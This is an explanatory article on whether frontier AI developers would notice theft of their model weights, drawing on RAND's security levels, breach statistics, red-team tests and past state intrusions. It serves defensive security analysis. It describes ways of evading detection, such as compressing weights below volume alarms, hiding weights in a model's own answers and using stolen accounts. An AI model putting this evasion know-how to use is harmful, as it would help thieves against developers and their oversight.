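# Whether a frontier AI developer would detect that its model weights had been stolen

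## What would be stolen and what it means to detect the theft

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the output becomes useful, so the finished weights contain whatever the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

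Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, mostly keep their weights closed. Customers exchange text with the model, while the weights stay on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls. This gives rivals and foreign intelligence services a reason to steal the weights. Whether a developer would notice a theft is a separate question from whether it could prevent one, and it is harder to study because undetected thefts are not reported.

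*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, singles out the weights rather than the code or the training data because building a comparable model takes computing power, data and methods, while running a finished one takes far less. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Besides the weights and the computing power to run them, a thief needs only the architecture, the layout of the model's layers, which the weight file itself may reveal. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that a stolen research idea helps only a thief with the chips, data and engineers to exploit it, while a weight file is usable at once.

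### Size and copying

The size of the file follows from the number of weights and the precision at which the developer stores each one:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in 8 bits (one byte), two terabytes at 16 bits, and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Developers of closed models seldom publish these figures, but RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models had already reached a terabyte or more and that it expected them to grow.

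A terabyte of weights is harder to steal than customer records, which are much smaller, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a paper on shrinking the weights before moving them. But a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, and the thief may not need all of it. Models still work tolerably well at 4 bits per weight, so a thief can discard the rest of the precision. *Aggressive Compression* assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. RAND is less sure, because many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of the network work on any given input, and a quarter of such a model might already have dangerous capabilities. RAND advises planning as if the weights were at most a tenth of their size in memory. A thief might then need to move only 100 gigabytes or less to steal a one-terabyte model, which would not trigger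 an alarm set at one terabyte.

Copying the weights leaves the original file in place and unchanged, so the service keeps running and the file's checksum (a short number computed from its contents, used to reveal tampering) stays the same. A developer can therefore detect the theft only through traces of the copying or of the person who did it, such as a log entry for the read, a spike in network traffic or a stray file on another machine. The log entry exists only if someone had set up a system to record it, and the other two help only if someone looks for them.

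### Where the copies are

A developer always has more than one file to watch. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect its models: training, research on trained models, internal use, the service offered to the public, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

During training, the weights sit in the memory of a large cluster of chips, and the training software periodically saves a complete snapshot, called a checkpoint, to storage. A late checkpoint can be nearly as good as the finished model. Once training ends, researchers use the finished weights for testing or further training. RAND warns that a company's network may hold several untracked copies, for instance because a researcher moved one to a separate server to work on it. It also warns that much popular software for debugging and for studying a model's inner workings gives the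 user full read access to the weights.

Once the model goes on sale, the developer loads its weights onto inference servers, which answer users' requests, and a busy service needs many copies. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but they must be decrypted before an ordinary chip can compute with them. *Aggressive Compression* therefore assumes that the thief has compromised an inference server and can already reach the unencrypted weights. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing, in which the hardware itself shields data during use, would be a major improvement, though in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production. Cloud companies and some customers hold further copies, which the developer may be unable to monitor.

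A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of the weights, so to detect a theft the developer needs reliable records wherever a copy is stored. RAND treats gathering the copies into a few controlled places as a precondition for most other controls.

### Where a theft could show

A theft over the network passes through several stages, and each leaves evidence of a different sort.

- **Entry.** The thief exploits a software flaw, logs in with a stolen password or recruits an employee. A foreign program or a login from an odd place may show it.
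- **Movement inside the network.** From the first machine the thief works towards the ones that hold the weights, collecting passwords and permissions on the way. Many intruders "live off the land": they use the victim's own administrative tools, so there is little foreign software to find.
- **Access to the files.** A log can record which account opened the weights. With a stolen account the entry carries a colleague's name, and a thief who reads the weights out of an inference server's memory may never open the stored file at all.
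- **Data leaving.** The weights join the company's egress, the total flow of data out of its network. A fast transfer stands out by its volume, so the thief has reason to go slowly or to hide the data in ordinary-looking traffic. *Aggressive Compression* has its attacker open fake customer accounts and smuggle the weights out inside the model's own answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a monitor for smuggling of this kind and found that, against a well-informed attacker, success depended on the model and its serving system as much as on the monitor.
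- **Later use.** The thief runs the model on other hardware, which sends nothing back to the developer. Only the behaviour of a product, a published file or an informant could reveal it.

The company has five chances to detect the theft, but they are not independent. An intruder who gains control of the administrator accounts, and through them the logs, may be able to hide from the company at several stages at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief had an even chance of escaping notice at each of the first four stages. If those chances were independent, the thief would get through all four unseen one time in sixteen. The more the stages tend to fail together, the closer the chance of escape comes to one in two. This dependence is why RAND asks for separate layers of defence that each hold when all the others have failed.

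Some thefts also skip stages. An employee with permission to use the weights doesn't need to break in or move through the network, and someone who carries out a drive adds no outbound network traffic. If the thief takes a partner's copy, every stage before the thief uses the weights happens on machines that don't belong to the developer.

### Four outcomes, and two things to know

When the developer learns of a theft matters about as much as whether it does. If the security team stops the transfer in progress, the thief leaves with only part of the file, which may or may not be worth having. If the developer discovers the theft within days, it cannot get the copy back, but the logs are probably intact, the company can close the entry point, and the authorities can prepare for the model's misuse. After months or years, the company may have deleted the records that would have shown what the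 intruder took, and the thief may have copied later models as well. If nobody ever discovers the theft, outsiders cannot use a count of known thefts to distinguish the company from one that had nothing stolen.

The developer can also learn that an intruder was present without learning that the weights left. Finding a hidden program on a server establishes presence, but establishing loss takes records of what the intruder's accounts read and what then went out over the network, going back to the first day of the intrusion. With such records, a company can confirm the theft or rule it out. Without them, it can only report that it has no evidence that the weights left, which would be true even if it had kept no egress records at all. The developer may discover the intrusion within a week and confirm the loss a year later or never. Evidence of theft can also come first, if a model suspiciously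 similar to the developer's appears abroad before anyone has found a break-in.

### RAND's framework

RAND's 2024 report is the usual starting point for discussions of weight security. It draws on published cases and interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of advancing towards the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered supplies and armed break-ins. Some would be much easier for a defender to notice than others. Exploiting a software flaw may leave traces on a server, while a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from a machine's physical emissions, may leave none.

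RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and matches each to a security level (SL1 to SL5) that should probably defeat it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the five classes in full. The sums in the table are upper limits on the budget for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Size of the operation | Main additions that bear on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
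| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Records that nobody can edit; control of stray copies; staff on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Automated alarms for unusual traffic; manual review of samples; regular searches for intruders; decoys |
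| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level groups (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Hardware protection for the logs; alarms over all of them; staged attempts to take the weights out |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | Supervised access for everyone; frequent device inspections |

At SL3, alarms should trigger on jumps in volume, long connections and more output than a human could read. They should also add up activity across all users, so that a thief cannot hide by spreading the work over many accounts. The decoys might include a fake set of weights on a server that no employee has reason to touch, though RAND notes that many experts think such decoys are ineffective. SL5 relies mostly on prevention, especially storing weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection.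 RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. In a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, some of the same researchers proposed a national effort to get there.

The framework's terms are now in common use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, presents its monitoring scheme as a step from SL3 to SL4. But the levels rate a system by which attackers it would probably thwart, and the 1-to-5 scores that RAND's experts gave each attack vector estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Neither gives the probability that the victim would detect the theft. The experts also agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder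 an OC5 operation.

RAND's one direct claim about discovery is that most advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled and usually state-backed groups that settle into a network, go undetected for years. It cites an earlier RAND study of how long software flaws stay secret, which doesn't measure how long intruders go undetected. RAND also reports that, according to many of its national security interviewees, the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they know of never became public. This testimony is about secrecy rather than detection, since somebody had detected those attacks, possibly including the victims.

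### The public record to late 2026

No public report up to late November 2026 appears to confirm the theft of a leading developer's closed weights. The incidents that made news that autumn concerned other things. Researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The blogger thezvi recounted in *AI #192* that testers had also entered Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in third-party software. He added that testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important recent hacks. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

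The companies' complaints of copying are mostly about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) covered the warnings to government in September. By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). Distillation happens through customer traffic, which the developer can inspect, and doesn't involve moving the weights.

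RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaks became known because copies appeared in public. An intelligence service that wanted a model for its own use would have no reason to post it.

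## Breach statistics and estimates of what is never found

Since no leading developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its closed weights, nobody can calculate how often developers notice one. The closest available figures come from other kinds of breaches at other organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) is a report by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that organisations hire to investigate intrusions. It records how victims learned of the targeted attacks that Mandiant investigated in 2025, over more than 500,000 hours of work.

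### How long intruders stay

Mandiant defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a network before detection. The median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The 2025 median was 122 days for both espionage groups and North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for their government. Both groups resemble plausible weight thieves more closely than the average intruder does. A foreign intelligence service would behave like the espionage groups, and the IT workers are insiders with legitimate accounts. Several of them kept their jobs for more than a year before their employers found out.

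The way the victim found out makes a large difference to the dwell time.

| Who noticed first | Share of all cases | Median dwell time, all cases | Share of ransomware cases | Median dwell time, ransomware | Share of other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 9 days | 41% | 12 days | 53% |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security firm | 34% | about 25 days | 15% | 8 days | 37% |
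| The attacker, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 7 days | 44% | 5 days | 10% |
| All | 100% | 14 days | 100% | 9 days | 100% |

The victim's staff catch the conspicuous intruders early, which leaves the quieter ones for outsiders to find, so the longer dwell time in cases reported by outsiders doesn't mean that outsiders are slow.

Ransomware attackers encrypt the victim's files and demand payment to restore them, so they have to reveal the intrusion to get paid. The dwell time therefore ends when the attacker chooses, whether or not the victim has any working defences. About 48% of ransomware cases came to light within a week and none lasted more than a year. These cases pull the overall median down, but only to a limited extent, because ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Among the other cases, 40.5% came to light within a week and 59.2% within 30 days, so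 their median, like the overall median, lies between 8 and 30 days. The gap between 14 days and 122 days exists mainly because most intrusions of every sort are short and espionage is a minority of them. Espionage groups made up 16% of the attacker groups that Mandiant encountered.

The full distribution shows the slow cases better than the median does. About 12% of all intrusions in the 2025 data had lasted more than six months when they were discovered, and 6% more than a year.

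Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011, when 94% of victims learned of the breach from someone else, to 146 days in 2015, a figure that SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) also uses for comparison. Mandiant concludes that dwell times are getting shorter over the long term. Better monitoring probably explains part of the decline, but a rising share of criminals who announce themselves would also have shortened the median, even if companies had become no better at finding spies.

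Dwell time also ends when someone discovers the intruder, whether or not they discover a theft. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. The other 60% includes intruders who took nothing and intruders who took something without leaving evidence, and the published figures don't separate them. Long intrusions make the two harder to tell apart. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the shorter executive edition, puts the average dwell time at 393 days in cases involving Brickstorm. This hidden program gives intruders lasting access and often sits on network equipment that security software can't monitor. Organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. A victim with that policy that discovered an average Brickstorm intrusion would have lost the records of its first 303 days. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's announcement of the findings, Kutscher (2026) concludes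 that such victims cannot see how the intruder got in or how far the intrusion reached.

A state that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to demand a ransom. In Mandiant's non-ransomware cases, excluding the 10% in which the attacker gave notice, the victim's own staff were the first to discover the breach 59% of the time. This figure covers only breaches that somebody found, so it can't be read as a developer's chance of detecting a theft by itself.

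### The missing breaches

Mandiant investigates only intrusions that someone has noticed. If another 100 breaches went undiscovered for every 100 in its files, the victims' own staff would have caught 52 out of 200, or 26%, instead of 52%. With 300 undiscovered breaches for every 100 in the files, the rate would be 13%. Mandiant's data are compatible with either rate, and with no undiscovered breaches at all. The median time to detection has the same problem. If undiscovered breaches outnumbered discovered ones, the typical victim would never find out, and the 14-day median would describe only the minority that did.

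Timing also distorts the statistics. An intrusion that began in 2025 and is discovered in 2028 will count in a later year's statistics. If intrusions become more common each year, fast discoveries will be overrepresented in any one year, because they come from that year's intrusions, while slow discoveries come from earlier years with fewer intrusions.

Some selection effects work in the other direction. A company that catches an intruder within an hour and closes the account has little reason to pay Mandiant, so the published figures also omit many quick detections. It is therefore hard to say whether they overstate how well defenders detect ordinary crime, but they probably do for espionage, because spies try to stay undetected.

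Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) shows how much breach statistics depend on the way cases enter a dataset. The US telecoms company collected more than 31,000 security incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, in 145 countries from late 2024 to late 2025. Almost a hundred contributors supplied the data, among them forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers. Ransomware accounts for 48% of Verizon's breaches and 13% of Mandiant's investigations, over nearly the same period. Part of the difference arises because Mandiant also counts intrusions in which nobody took data. Another part arises because Verizon increased its bulk collection of data on public extortion campaigns, espionage campaigns and the activity of ransomware groups. Ransomware groups publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, which makes those victims easy to count, whereas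 victims of espionage enter the data only after someone has exposed the campaign.

Verizon classifies breaches by motive, and Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, lists espionage as a motive in 13% of them. Verizon puts the share at 21% in education, 15% in manufacturing, 3% in finance and 2% in healthcare, but warns that such differences partly reflect how much each sector has to report. Hospitals, for example, usually have a legal duty to disclose the loss of patient records, so healthcare contributes many financially motivated breaches, which lowers its espionage share.

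Verizon counts an event as a breach only when disclosure of data to an unauthorised party is confirmed, so potential exposure doesn't qualify. If an intruder reached a developer's weights and the developer had no records of what left the network, Verizon would class the event as an incident rather than a breach. If a thief hides the copying well enough, the theft will therefore be missing from the breach statistics even when the victim has found the break-in.

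### Estimating the hidden cases from overlap

There is a standard way to estimate how many cases everyone has missed. Ecologists use it to count animals that they can't see all at once. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. If a large share of the later catch carries marks, the first catch must have included a large share of the lake. The method is called capture-recapture, and it works for any two searches of the same population:

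N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases each search found, and m is the number both found. The formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every case is equally easy to find. The second search then finds the same fraction of the first search's cases as of the whole population, so m / n₁ = n₂ / N, and rearranging gives the formula.

For breaches, the victims' own security teams could conduct one search and outsiders, such as government agencies and security firms, could conduct the other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the victims' teams find 60 intrusions in an industry, outsiders find 40, and 20 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120 intrusions. The two lists contain 80 between them, so about 40 would remain undiscovered, and the combined detection rate would be 67%.

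The estimate fails when some intrusions are harder for everyone to find. Suppose an industry has really suffered 200 intrusions. Half are clumsy, and the victims and the outsiders each have a 50% chance of finding any one of them. The other half are stealthy, and each side has a 10% chance. On average the result would look like this:

| | True number | Found by victims | Found by outsiders | Found by both | Estimate |
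|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 100 |
| Stealthy | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| All together | 200 | 60 | 60 | 26 | 138 |

Together the two sides have found 94 intrusions. The pooled estimate suggests that about 44 remain hidden, but the real number is 106. The formula gives a low total when the overlap is large, on the assumption that both searches then cover the whole population well. Here most of the overlap consists of clumsy intrusions, which both sides were likely to find anyway. Whenever the two sides' chances of discovery rise and fall together, the overlap is too large and the total comes out too low. If the stealthy intrusions were completely invisible, the formula would give a total of 100 and miss all of them.

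Estimating each group separately solves the problem in theory, as the table shows, but the stealthy group produces an overlap of only about one case. By chance the overlap could be two, which would halve the estimate to 50, or zero, which would give no estimate. An analyst would also have to sort the cases into clumsy and stealthy in advance.

The estimate can also be too high. Once the police have told a company about an intruder, the company can no longer discover that intruder independently, so the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Mandiant's split of 52%, 34% and 14% cannot be used for the calculation because it assigns each case to whoever noticed first, so no case belongs to two groups. An estimate would need the number of cases that the victim and an outsider each found independently, and neither Mandiant nor Verizon presents its headline figures in that form.

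Since the 1990s, software engineers have used capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain after several reviewers have read the same code, based on how much the reviewers' findings overlap. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, is the best-known security study of overlapping discoveries. It examined more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) for flaws the software's makers had not known about. It estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a given stockpile within a year, and that a flaw stayed undisclosed for 6.9 years on average. RAND's 2024 remark that advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years is based on this study.

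If outsiders find the same share of all such flaws as they do of a typical stockpile, 5.7% a year, the total is about 17 times the number they find in a year. That estimate is probably too high, because the flaws in a private stockpile are unlikely to be typical. Their owners have reason to prefer flaws that others will not find, so outsiders would find a smaller share of a stockpile than of all flaws.

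The RAND result transfers only loosely to intrusions. Anyone with a copy of a program can look for flaws in it, and thousands of people do, but only the victim of an intrusion can search its own network thoroughly. Outsiders have to rely on the evidence that reaches them, such as traffic to a server that the attacker has used elsewhere. The study supports the idea that skilled people searching separately may find very different things, so what nobody has found may outnumber what has been found. It does not measure the fraction of break-ins that victims detect.

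### Staged break-ins

Red-team exercises avoid the problem of not knowing how many attacks took place. The testers attack an organisation with permission and can compare the number of attacks they made with the number the defenders noticed.

In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a red-team test against a federal civilian agency, which CISA (2024) did not name. The test was part of a programme called SilentShield, in which a team attacks without notice, imitating a state-backed intruder over a long period and measuring how long it can stay on the network. The team then works with the organisation on what it found. According to Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory (AA24-193A)* (2024), the whole assessment lasted eight months. ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that nobody at the agency noticed for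 five months.

The SilentShield team stayed hidden for five months, slightly longer than Mandiant's median of 122 days for espionage. Mandiant's cases ended when somebody found the intruder, but a SilentShield test moves from attack to cooperation by design, so the team might have stayed hidden for longer.

The failure had ordinary causes. SecurityWeek's *CISA Red Team Exercise Finds Critical Vulnerabilities in Federal Civilian Agency* lists weak separation between parts of the network, poor log collection, and defenders who looked mainly for signs of attacks they already knew. That focus works especially badly against intruders who live off the land, meaning they use tools already present on the network. A frontier developer may well have better logs than this agency, but the method of attack would be much the same. The test shows that a capable team can remain inside a government network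 for months without exotic hiding techniques.

The test is a sample of one, and one miss hardly distinguishes a 50% detection rate from a 5% one. An organisation that caught half of all such intruders would still have an even chance of missing any given one. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes another CISA test, of a critical infrastructure operator that had asked for the assessment. Organisations that volunteer may be more confident or more worried than average, and either way they are not a random sample.

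The Interior Department's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, ran a narrower test with many more attempts, described in a 2024 report. Its staff placed fake personal records, made to look genuine to security software, in one of the department's cloud systems. They then copied the records out using widely documented methods while watching the department's logs and incident reports for any reaction. They made more than 100 attempts in a week and removed more than a gigabyte of data. The department neither blocked nor detected any of the attempts.

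All 100 undetected attempts took place in the same week against the same cloud system, so one missing control could explain every failure, and the department might have caught all of them after fixing it. If the attempts had been independent, zero detections in 100 would put the true detection rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Because they weren't, the result is only weak evidence about organisations in general, though it is strong evidence about that system.

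The Interior tests are more relevant to weight theft than CISA's because they isolate the stage at which data leaves. Even on RAND's cautious assumption about compression, a thief would need about 100 gigabytes from a one-terabyte model, so a volume alarm that the gigabyte-scale Interior tests did not trigger might catch a theft of weights. However, data-loss prevention software commonly looks for recognisable content such as identity numbers. Weights are long runs of numbers with no such pattern, and after encryption they would look like any other encrypted file.

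### The chance of theft when there has been no alarm

A developer that has seen no sign of theft wants to know how much comfort to take from it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer once there are two inputs. One is the prior probability p, how likely the theft was before considering the silence. The other is the detection rate d, the chance that a theft would have raised an alarm by now. If we ignore false alarms:

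P(theft | no alarm) = p × (1 − d) / (1 − p × d)

This example assumes a 30% prior probability that a developer's weights have been stolen and a 50% chance that a theft is detected. Both numbers are invented, and the breach statistics establish neither. Of 100 such developers, 30 would have had their weights stolen, and 15 of those would have received an alarm. The other 85 would have heard nothing, including 15 whose weights were also stolen. The chance of theft given no alarm is therefore 15 / 85, or about 18%.

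So the absence of an alarm has reduced the probability from 30% to 18%, a real reduction but a modest one. The result depends on the inputs as follows, again with invented values:

| Prior probability of theft | Detection rate 10% | Detection rate 50% | Detection rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 30% | 28% | 18% | 4% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 9% |

Finding no sign of theft barely changes the probability that the weights were stolen if the detection rate, d, is 10%, but it is close to reassuring if d is 90%. Most of the disagreement between a relaxed developer and a worried one could therefore come from different assumptions about d, which is the quantity breach statistics measure worst. Mandiant's 52% is the share of *discovered* breaches that victims found themselves, so it can't be used as an estimate of d and is compatible with almost any detection rate.

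The detection rate also depends on how long ago the theft happened. Suppose that a developer would eventually discover half of all thefts, and that half of those discoveries come within 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases. Four months after an intrusion began, the chance that the developer had discovered it would be only 25%, so finding nothing would lower a 30% prior probability of theft only to 24%. If the developer has found no sign of theft in the past quarter, that will be stronger evidence three years from now, provided the logs still exist and nothing has been found by then.

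A single detection rate also doesn't show differences between thieves. Suppose a clumsy thief and a skilled one each account for half of the 30% prior, and the developer would detect a theft by the clumsy one 90% of the time and by the skilled one 10% of the time. The average detection rate is still 50%, and the probability of theft given no detection is still 18%. But if the weights were stolen without the developer noticing, the odds are nine to one that the skilled thief took them.

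## State intrusions discovered months or years after they began

A few thefts by skilled intruders have become public in enough detail to show how they were detected. In each of the five cases below, investigators or reporters suspected a foreign state, and at least one victim noticed the intrusion late or heard of it from someone else. Some of the dates come from only one source.

| Victim | Start | First discovery | Time undetected | First detailed public account |
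|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel, telecoms equipment | 2000 or earlier | 2004 | About four years | February 2012 |
| NXP, computer chips | Late 2017 | January 2020 | A little over two years | November 2023 |
| SolarWinds and its customers | Perhaps spring 2020 | Late November 2020 | Up to about eight months | December 2020 |
| Microsoft and its email customers | May 2023 for the emails; unknown for the stolen key | June 2023 | About a month for the emails; unknown for the key | July 2023 |
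| F5, network equipment | Late 2023 | August 2025 | About 20 months | October 2025 |

### Nortel

Intruders had access to the network of Nortel, a Canadian telecoms company, from at least 2000. They used passwords stolen from seven top executives, including the chief executive, to download technical papers, research reports, business plans and employees' emails, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Nortel Penetrated by Hackers Since at Least 2000*. Downloads made with an executive's stolen password look much like the executive's own downloads in the company's records.

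Brian Shields, who worked at Nortel for 19 years and led its internal investigation, found the breach in 2004. Datamation reports that the company failed to take adequate measures and that the attacks continued on and off until 2009, when Nortel filed for bankruptcy. That year, Shields found rootkits, programs that hide themselves from a computer's user, on company laptops. The rootkits were sending emails and other sensitive material through an encrypted channel to servers near Beijing, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012). Shields said in *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012) that the intruders had hidden the software so deeply that Nortel needed years to learn the extent of the intrusion.

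Nortel therefore took about four years to discover the intruders and then failed to remove them for another five. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it closed one stolen account and assumed the intrusion was over. The intruders could then steal its next model through a program it had not found.

Nobody has proved who the thieves worked for. The Chinese government denied involvement, and Graham Cluley of the security firm Sophos pointed out that someone elsewhere could have taken over the Chinese server that received the data. Most of what the public knows comes from Shields, through a February 2012 Wall Street Journal story. According to CRN's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Snooped On Nortel For Years*, he also said that Nortel had not told prospective buyers of its business units about the hack.

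### NXP

The theft from NXP, a large Dutch chip maker, is the closest of the five to a theft of weights, because the intruders wanted technical files and kept coming back for new ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023) dates the breach from late 2017 to early 2020 and lists China as the suspected sponsor. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT provides some first-hand support for the start date. It described a break-in at an unnamed European chip maker in "early Q4 2017", and according to Fudzilla, the newspaper NRC cited that description in its account of the NXP case.

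The group, known as Chimera, used account details from earlier data breaches at other organisations, according to IO+'s *Chinese cyber espionage exposes years-long grip on Dutch chip giant*. SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* reports that the group also guessed passwords by brute force and changed phone numbers to get around two-factor authentication. The intruders then searched mailboxes and network drives for chip designs. Fox-IT found that Chimera sent stolen data to ordinary cloud services from companies such as Microsoft and Dropbox.

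The intruders checked NXP's systems for new data every few weeks, according to NL Times. If they did so every three weeks, they made about 40 visits before NXP discovered the intrusion.

NXP learned of the theft through an airline. In September 2019 hackers tried to get into the reservation systems of Transavia, a subsidiary of KLM. Transavia noticed a month later, reported it to the Dutch data protection authority and brought in Fox-IT. Investigators saw the hackers connecting to internet addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. Van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years* instead describes the connections as coming from NXP's addresses. Either way, the intruders had linked two of their victims, so someone investigating one could see the other. Transavia alerted NXP in January 2020, and NXP immediately asked Fox-IT for help.

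SC Media reports that NXP would not have discovered the breach without the Transavia case. Nobody can test that claim, but NXP had missed the intruders for more than two years. IO+ counts seven Taiwanese chip makers among Chimera's other victims.

NXP confirmed that it had lost intellectual property. Van Gerven writes that the intruders transferred "large amounts" of sensitive data, but that it is still unclear which designs and software they took. NXP mentioned the breach in several annual reports and said it did not expect a material effect on its business. That is a financial forecast, and it could be accurate even if a rival held a complete chip design. A developer whose weights had been stolen and taken abroad might likewise see no change in its revenue for a long time.

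### SolarWinds and FireEye

SolarWinds is a US company whose Orion software helps large organisations monitor their computer systems. Intruders hid malicious code in Orion's official updates, which customers then installed. SolarWinds said in a legal filing that nearly 18,000 customers might have received the code, according to Krebs on Security (2020).

One of those customers, the security company FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, discovered the intrusion. In written testimony on the House Oversight Democrats' website, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said the first sign came in late November 2020, when an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Mandia noted that this happens often when a popular new phone comes out. FireEye contacted the employee, who said he had not registered a new phone. Mandia called it a "severity-zero"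 alert that proved to be evidence of a major break-in, according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*.

More than 100 employees then worked on the case for weeks. They went through 50,000 lines of source code to find the hidden program in the SolarWinds software, a Mandiant executive said in Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020). That article dates FireEye's discovery of its own breach to December, but the November date is more reliable because it comes from Mandia's first-hand testimony. FireEye announced its own breach on 8 December and the wider campaign on 13 December, according to Ashdown's *Hack reveals wider campaign by foreign intelligence service*.

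The intruders stole the tools FireEye used to test its clients' security. Government agencies and roughly 100 companies were also victims, according to CyberScoop. The intruders had searched FireEye's systems for specific keywords, which suggested to investigators that they had particular intelligence goals. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) now attributes the activity to APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence.

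FireEye could say only that the campaign may have begun as early as spring 2020. The intruders must have reached SolarWinds' own systems before then, because they had to alter the update before any customer could install it. About 18,000 customers installed the update, but the intruders used the opening against only about 100 of them, so each customer had to work out from its own records whether it was affected.

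### Microsoft

In 2023 Storm-0558, a group that US investigators link to the Chinese government, read emails that Microsoft hosted for other organisations. The best account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's cooperation.

The intruders, known as Storm-0558, used a secret signing key to forge tokens, the digital passes that let users into their mailboxes. Microsoft's login system uses such keys to certify tokens. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its checks meant that the forged tokens also worked on government and business mailboxes.

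The US State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security team saw anomalies in access to its mail systems, and the next day a custom rule called "Big Yellow Taxi" set off several alerts. The rule analysed a mailbox access log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The rule had produced false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal. The department rated it a moderate event but investigated, and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

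Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen a password or taken over a device, and it took ten days to discover the forged authentication tokens. It eventually identified 22 victim organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The intruders had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department detected the theft of its emails after about a month, but Microsoft learned that the key had been stolen only because the thieves used it. Microsoft's teams examined 46 hypotheses, from an insider to a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption, and nine months later still could not show how or when the key was stolen. Storm-0558 had accessed Microsoft documents in 2021 while apparently looking for information about the company's identity systems, but nobody has established a link to the key. In principle, the theft could have happened at any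 time in the roughly seven years between the key's creation in 2016 and its use in May 2023.

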